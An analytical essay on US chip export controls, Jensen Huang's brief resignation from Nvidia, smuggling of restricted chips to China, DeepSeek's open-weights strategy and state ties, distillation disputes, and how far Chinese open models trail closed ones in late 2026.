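Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, after a board investigation of his conduct. The same day, Sharp published an essay called *Jensen Huang Was Always Going to Lose*. The title is a judgment of Huang's chances against Washington, and someone can agree with it without thinking that Washington was right.

*Obituaries* (Thompson, 2026) argued that the real cause was Huang's long fight against the controls. Washington had come to regard Nvidia as a defense contractor, and Huang had never adjusted. Thompson wrote that Nvidia did the "bare minimum" to follow the letter of the rules and ignored their spirit, beginning with the A800. In January 2025 he had stressed that DeepSeek's H800s were legal. In 2026 he put more weight on how Nvidia had kept them legal, though he also noted that the rules allowed renting advanced chips to Chinese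 companies abroad.

Huang returned to the job after 11 days. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reported that he still favored selling chips to China. After his return, congressional investigations and worries about export controls continued to weigh on Nvidia's business in China and Southeast Asia, according to The Star's *Jensen Huang's return steadies Nvidia* (2026). The administration was divided. PBS News' *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of failing to keep Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China.

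SemiAnalysis estimated in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total had ended up in China despite the export controls. The estimate excludes chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power 750,000 to a million chips. Amodei had doubted that anyone could smuggle that many.

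The estimate comes from a private model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, but Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) published some of the supporting trade data in *No Red Flags*. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Much of this gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went first, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary ones.

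Nanos and colleagues value the trade visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026. Amodei had said it would be hard to hide $10 billion. In a sense he was right, since anyone could find this trade in customs data, but he was too optimistic about whether anyone would stop it. The $11 billion is only about a tenth of what Nvidia's data center business sold in a single quarter that year. The true total is probably larger, because public statistics do not capture everything. SemiAnalysis believes that the largest source of diverted chips is re-export from the United States. Even so, the controls were keeping China's share of the world's best chips well below what it could have bought in an open market.

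Washington next targeted rented chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal finding that large data centers in Malaysia had become a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies. He calls this a system that the US government had chosen. On 16 November, the Commerce Department moved to cut off this access by requiring licenses for data centers in Malaysia and four other countries. The rule appeared in the Federal Register three days later. Patience (2026), in *No Leather Jacket Required*, describes it as a restriction on renting American chips to Chinese companies.

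Companies reacted quickly to the rule. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks suspended loans for related projects, according to Nanos and colleagues. DeepSeek also put limits on its free users that month. A shortage of compute would explain that, but so would a rise in demand, and the rule was too new to be the obvious cause. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States itself and use them from abroad.

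## Open weights, distillation and DeepSeek's standing in Beijing

Export rules can restrict chips but not published research, and DeepSeek published most of its methods along with its weights. This was one reason Sharp rejected the most popular comparison of January 2025, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's description of R1 as "AI's Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union put the Sputnik satellite into orbit in 1957, before the United States had launched one.

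### The Sputnik comparison

Sharp answered in Stratechery's weekly summary. He granted that there were "echoes" of 1957 and thought the shock was probably healthy for an American technology industry that had grown arrogant and complacent. But he saw an "obvious distinction". To match DeepSeek, the Russians would have had to reach space and then explain "in great detail how they got there". Sharp was recommending an update by Thompson that he said explored this angle, so the idea may be partly Thompson's.

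The case for the comparison rests on surprise. Lennart Heim, a chip researcher, told the Associated Press that no Chinese company had come so close so quickly before. He had thought of OpenAI as "the king of the hill" that nobody could catch, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Thompson's first reason for the panic was the same surprise, since Americans had widely assumed that China was worse at software. DeepSeek's openness does not weaken this argument, because a company that can explain how it built such a model has shown that it can build one.

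Sputnik was the first satellite, whereas R1 followed OpenAI's o1, and OpenAI had already demonstrated a much stronger successor, o3. Sputnik was also a state project, unlike R1. Sharp's distinction matters most for what Americans could do next, since their engineers could read DeepSeek's papers and copy its methods, though not its training data, which DeepSeek kept private.

Openness also gave DeepSeek many foreign users, which the Soviet space program never had. These users soon got used to Chinese models. In January 2026, *No Business Model*, an essay on DeepSeek's first year of fame, predicted that DeepSeek's next release would not shock the market in the same way, because Chinese labs were releasing solid open models every other month or so.

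### Why DeepSeek gives its models away

Liang Wenfeng had explained his reasons in a July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated. He said that secrecy gives a company only a temporary lead when a technology is changing fast, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He expected DeepSeek's lasting advantage to be its team. He also said that engineers enjoy seeing other people build on their work, so publishing would earn the company respect and help it hire.

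Kevin Xu, an investor who used to work at GitHub, told ChinaTalk that many Chinese engineers of Liang's generation learned their trade on Western open-source software and later wanted Western companies to use theirs. He described their motive as partly national pride, since Chinese technology got little respect and people usually attributed it to cheating or stealing. He also thought Liang's rare interviews were recruitment pitches as well, because many engineers will accept a lower salary for the freedom to publish. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, replied that DeepSeek reportedly paid its young recruits very well anyway.

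Liang said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing. This is hard to reconcile with his remark in the same interview that technology has no secrets but takes time and money to copy. If so, a company that publishes gives up the head start it would have had while others worked out its methods. Liang could accept this loss because he was not yet trying to sell much.

Thompson gave a commercial reason in the Stratechery FAQ. If customers come to see AI models as interchangeable, the company with the lowest costs wins, and DeepSeek had very low costs. He pointed out that China had come to dominate other industries this way, while American companies usually try to make a distinctive product and charge more for it.

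Thompson's argument explains why low costs are valuable, but not why DeepSeek would tell its rivals how to achieve them. A cloud company can run R1 on its own servers and sell access without paying anything toward the research. The argument works only together with Liang's, that DeepSeek can give away its current cost-saving methods if its team will find more next year.

DeepSeek's own figures give Thompson some support. In February 2025 the company calculated that a day's use of its models would bring in $562,027 at R1's full price, a profit of 545 percent over cost, which implies a daily cost of about $87,000. DeepSeek cautioned that its real revenue was much lower, because its app was free and it offered discounts. Even so, it could apparently charge far less than OpenAI and still make money on each answer. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang told investors in 2026 that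 most revenue came from business customers, and put the year's total roughly in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies that run the models on their own servers pay DeepSeek nothing, so these customers must be paying to use the models on DeepSeek's servers.

### A company's choice or a national strategy?

In his FAQ, Thompson wrote that DeepSeek, rather than China, was open-sourcing the model. The evidence from before R1 supports him. DeepSeek was already publishing its work when, as ChinaTalk reported, people in China's AI community rarely mentioned it. Xu said Liang had tried and failed to raise venture capital, so his hedge fund, High-Flyer, had to pay for everything. Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* calls Liang a disruptor within China too, because most Chinese AI companies were content to build products on Meta's open models.

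Some Americans suspected that Beijing had timed R1's release to coincide with Donald Trump's inauguration. Xu was unconvinced, because DeepSeek had released V3 the day after Christmas and R1 on a day when Americans were paying attention only to Trump, both very poor dates for a company seeking publicity.

Chinese officials were interested in DeepSeek by then. On the day R1 came out, Liang attended a symposium with Premier Li Qiang. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters report carried by Fidelity, describes Liang as a youthful figure among gray-haired academics, officials and heads of state conglomerates, there to comment on government policy. In their Lunar New Year episode, Sharp and Bishop discussed what the meeting might mean for DeepSeek's future. Liang also attended Xi Jinping's symposium for private companies on 17 February, as did Alibaba co-founder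 Jack Ma, whose business empire had been the best-known target of Xi's crackdown on technology companies.

Official favor could have changed DeepSeek quickly, but Xu guessed in early 2025 that it could stay as it was for another year or two. It did so for about a year and a half, until it closed its first round of outside funding in June 2026. The Information reported that a competitor, Anthropic's Mythos model, had prompted the round, which raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). According to a Chinese article that Sinocism (2026) published in translation, Liang himself put in 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and the state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund 1 billion.

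The article values DeepSeek at 367.5 billion yuan before the new money, so the state fund's stake is roughly a quarter of one percent (1 ÷ 417.5). The stake gives Beijing almost no voting power, but Beijing hardly needs shares to influence a Chinese company. Leaked minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors suggest that this influence affects which chips DeepSeek buys. According to ChinaTalk's account, Huawei had allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, and Liang said the main reason for spending money on Huawei was to support Chinese hardware. He also said DeepSeek needed these chips less than its larger competitors did, because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

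The minutes may not be authentic. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, wrote that Bloomberg had not verified them. But Fan and Li also reported that Liang suspended a second funding round, partly out of frustration at the leak, which would be surprising if the minutes were invented. Liang had promised investors in at least one meeting that DeepSeek would keep developing open models.

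Bishop told TBPN in February 2026 that the Chinese government wanted to embed AI throughout the economy and society, from WeChat to medical advice, under a plan called AI Plus. He said it was less focused on enormous models or on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Open weights suit this plan because a hospital or a city government can install a free model on its own computers. Many Chinese businesses and government offices connected DeepSeek's models to their systems in 2025, although ChinaTalk thinks much of this was a fad.

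DeepSeek does not fit Bishop's description well. Liang's goal is AGI, and he reportedly told investors that he had once considered shutting down DeepSeek's consumer products. Beijing also cares about the strongest models, since Bishop says it was willing to let companies buy H200s to train them. Most likely, Liang chose open weights for his own reasons and Beijing later found them useful.

### Distillation

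If DeepSeek learned mostly from American models, its progress shows how easily models can be copied more than it shows the strength of Chinese research. Thompson had no proof in January 2025 that DeepSeek had distilled GPT-4o or Claude, but wrote that "it would be odd if they didn't". He thought gaps in R1's abilities suggested some distillation from o1-pro, a more powerful version of o1. He also thought distillation was widespread and almost impossible to stop except by cutting off a user's access, so American labs were paying the whole cost of developing the leading models while everyone else benefited for free. Thompson thought this was probably the main economic reason Microsoft had become reluctant to fund OpenAI's largest data centers.

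Two days after the FAQ appeared, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, which would have broken OpenAI's terms of service.

Distillation explains R1's reasoning less well than it explains V3's general knowledge. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply collect the full version and train on it. R1-Zero had also learned without any worked solutions. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek later told the reviewers of its Nature paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3's training data, taken from the web, would have included text written by other AI models.

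That last point matters because R1-Zero's training works only if the base model can already answer some of the questions. If V3 had been trained on a lot of GPT-4o's output, R1-Zero would have benefited even though its own training included no worked solutions.

The dispute had become much bigger by 2026. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation in talks that July as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor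 among several.

The Chinese officials were right that distillation is a standard technique. American labs distill their own models, and DeepSeek's license for R1 explicitly lets anyone distill it. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, and calling distillation standard does not address the charge that Chinese companies broke those terms.

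It is hard to tell how much of China's progress came from distillation. Chinese companies are roughly a few months behind the leaders, which is where a company would tend to stay if it relied on distillation, or if it only learned from published research and avoided other people's mistakes. At a private meeting of Chinese researchers and investors in January 2025, which ChinaTalk also translated, participants estimated that followers needed only a tenth of the leaders' compute, because the leaders had to use compute on experiments that failed.

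### Chinese open models in late 2026

DeepSeek released R1 at a turning point for open models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of the most important ones. All four from 2023 are American or French. Of the nine between R1 and August 2026, eight are Chinese, none of them from DeepSeek, and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Several researchers have estimated how far these models trail the best closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) identifies when a closed model first matched an open model's score on an index of general ability. Epoch AI uses an index of its own. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the longest tasks the models can complete, based on how long they would take a person. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

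| Measure | How far open models trail |
|---|---|
| General index, best Chinese model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| General index, best American open model, same day | 177 days |
| Epoch AI's index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

Mozilla puts closed models' lead at 4.4 months. The length of task they can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so that lead means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power of 4.4 ÷ 5.5).

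The difference between public and private tests is a reason to distrust the smaller estimates. Developers can train a model on public questions, or very similar ones, which may raise its score more than its general ability. All of these comparisons also leave out models that American labs have built but not released.

The estimates disagree on whether China has gained ground since R1. By Raschka's method, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, counting from OpenAI's first preview of o1 in September 2024. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open model in December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1. Nobody has found the large Chinese lead that some people feared in January 2025, or the collapse that strict chip controls might have caused.

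These gaps weaken Thompson's idea that models were becoming commodities. A few months' lead is still worth a lot of money because, as Interconnects argues, the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible and open models are always catching up. Thompson's idea fits easier tasks better. Mozilla found that both open and closed models were good enough for tasks of under eight hours, and the best open model cost 60 percent as much as the closed leader. Stratechery later described Microsoft as "very incentivized to use Chinese models".

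Chinese companies also keep some models closed. In mid-November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights and said it rivaled the best American models, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba had kept earlier Max models closed too. The launch suggests that Alibaba finds Liang's reasons for openness less persuasive when it has a top model to sell.

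In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on AI, which worried foreign companies and researchers who depended on Chinese open models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argued that Beijing was making clear that it could cut off the supply, but was not doing so. Such controls could block future releases, whatever Liang has promised his investors, but Beijing cannot recall weights people have already downloaded.
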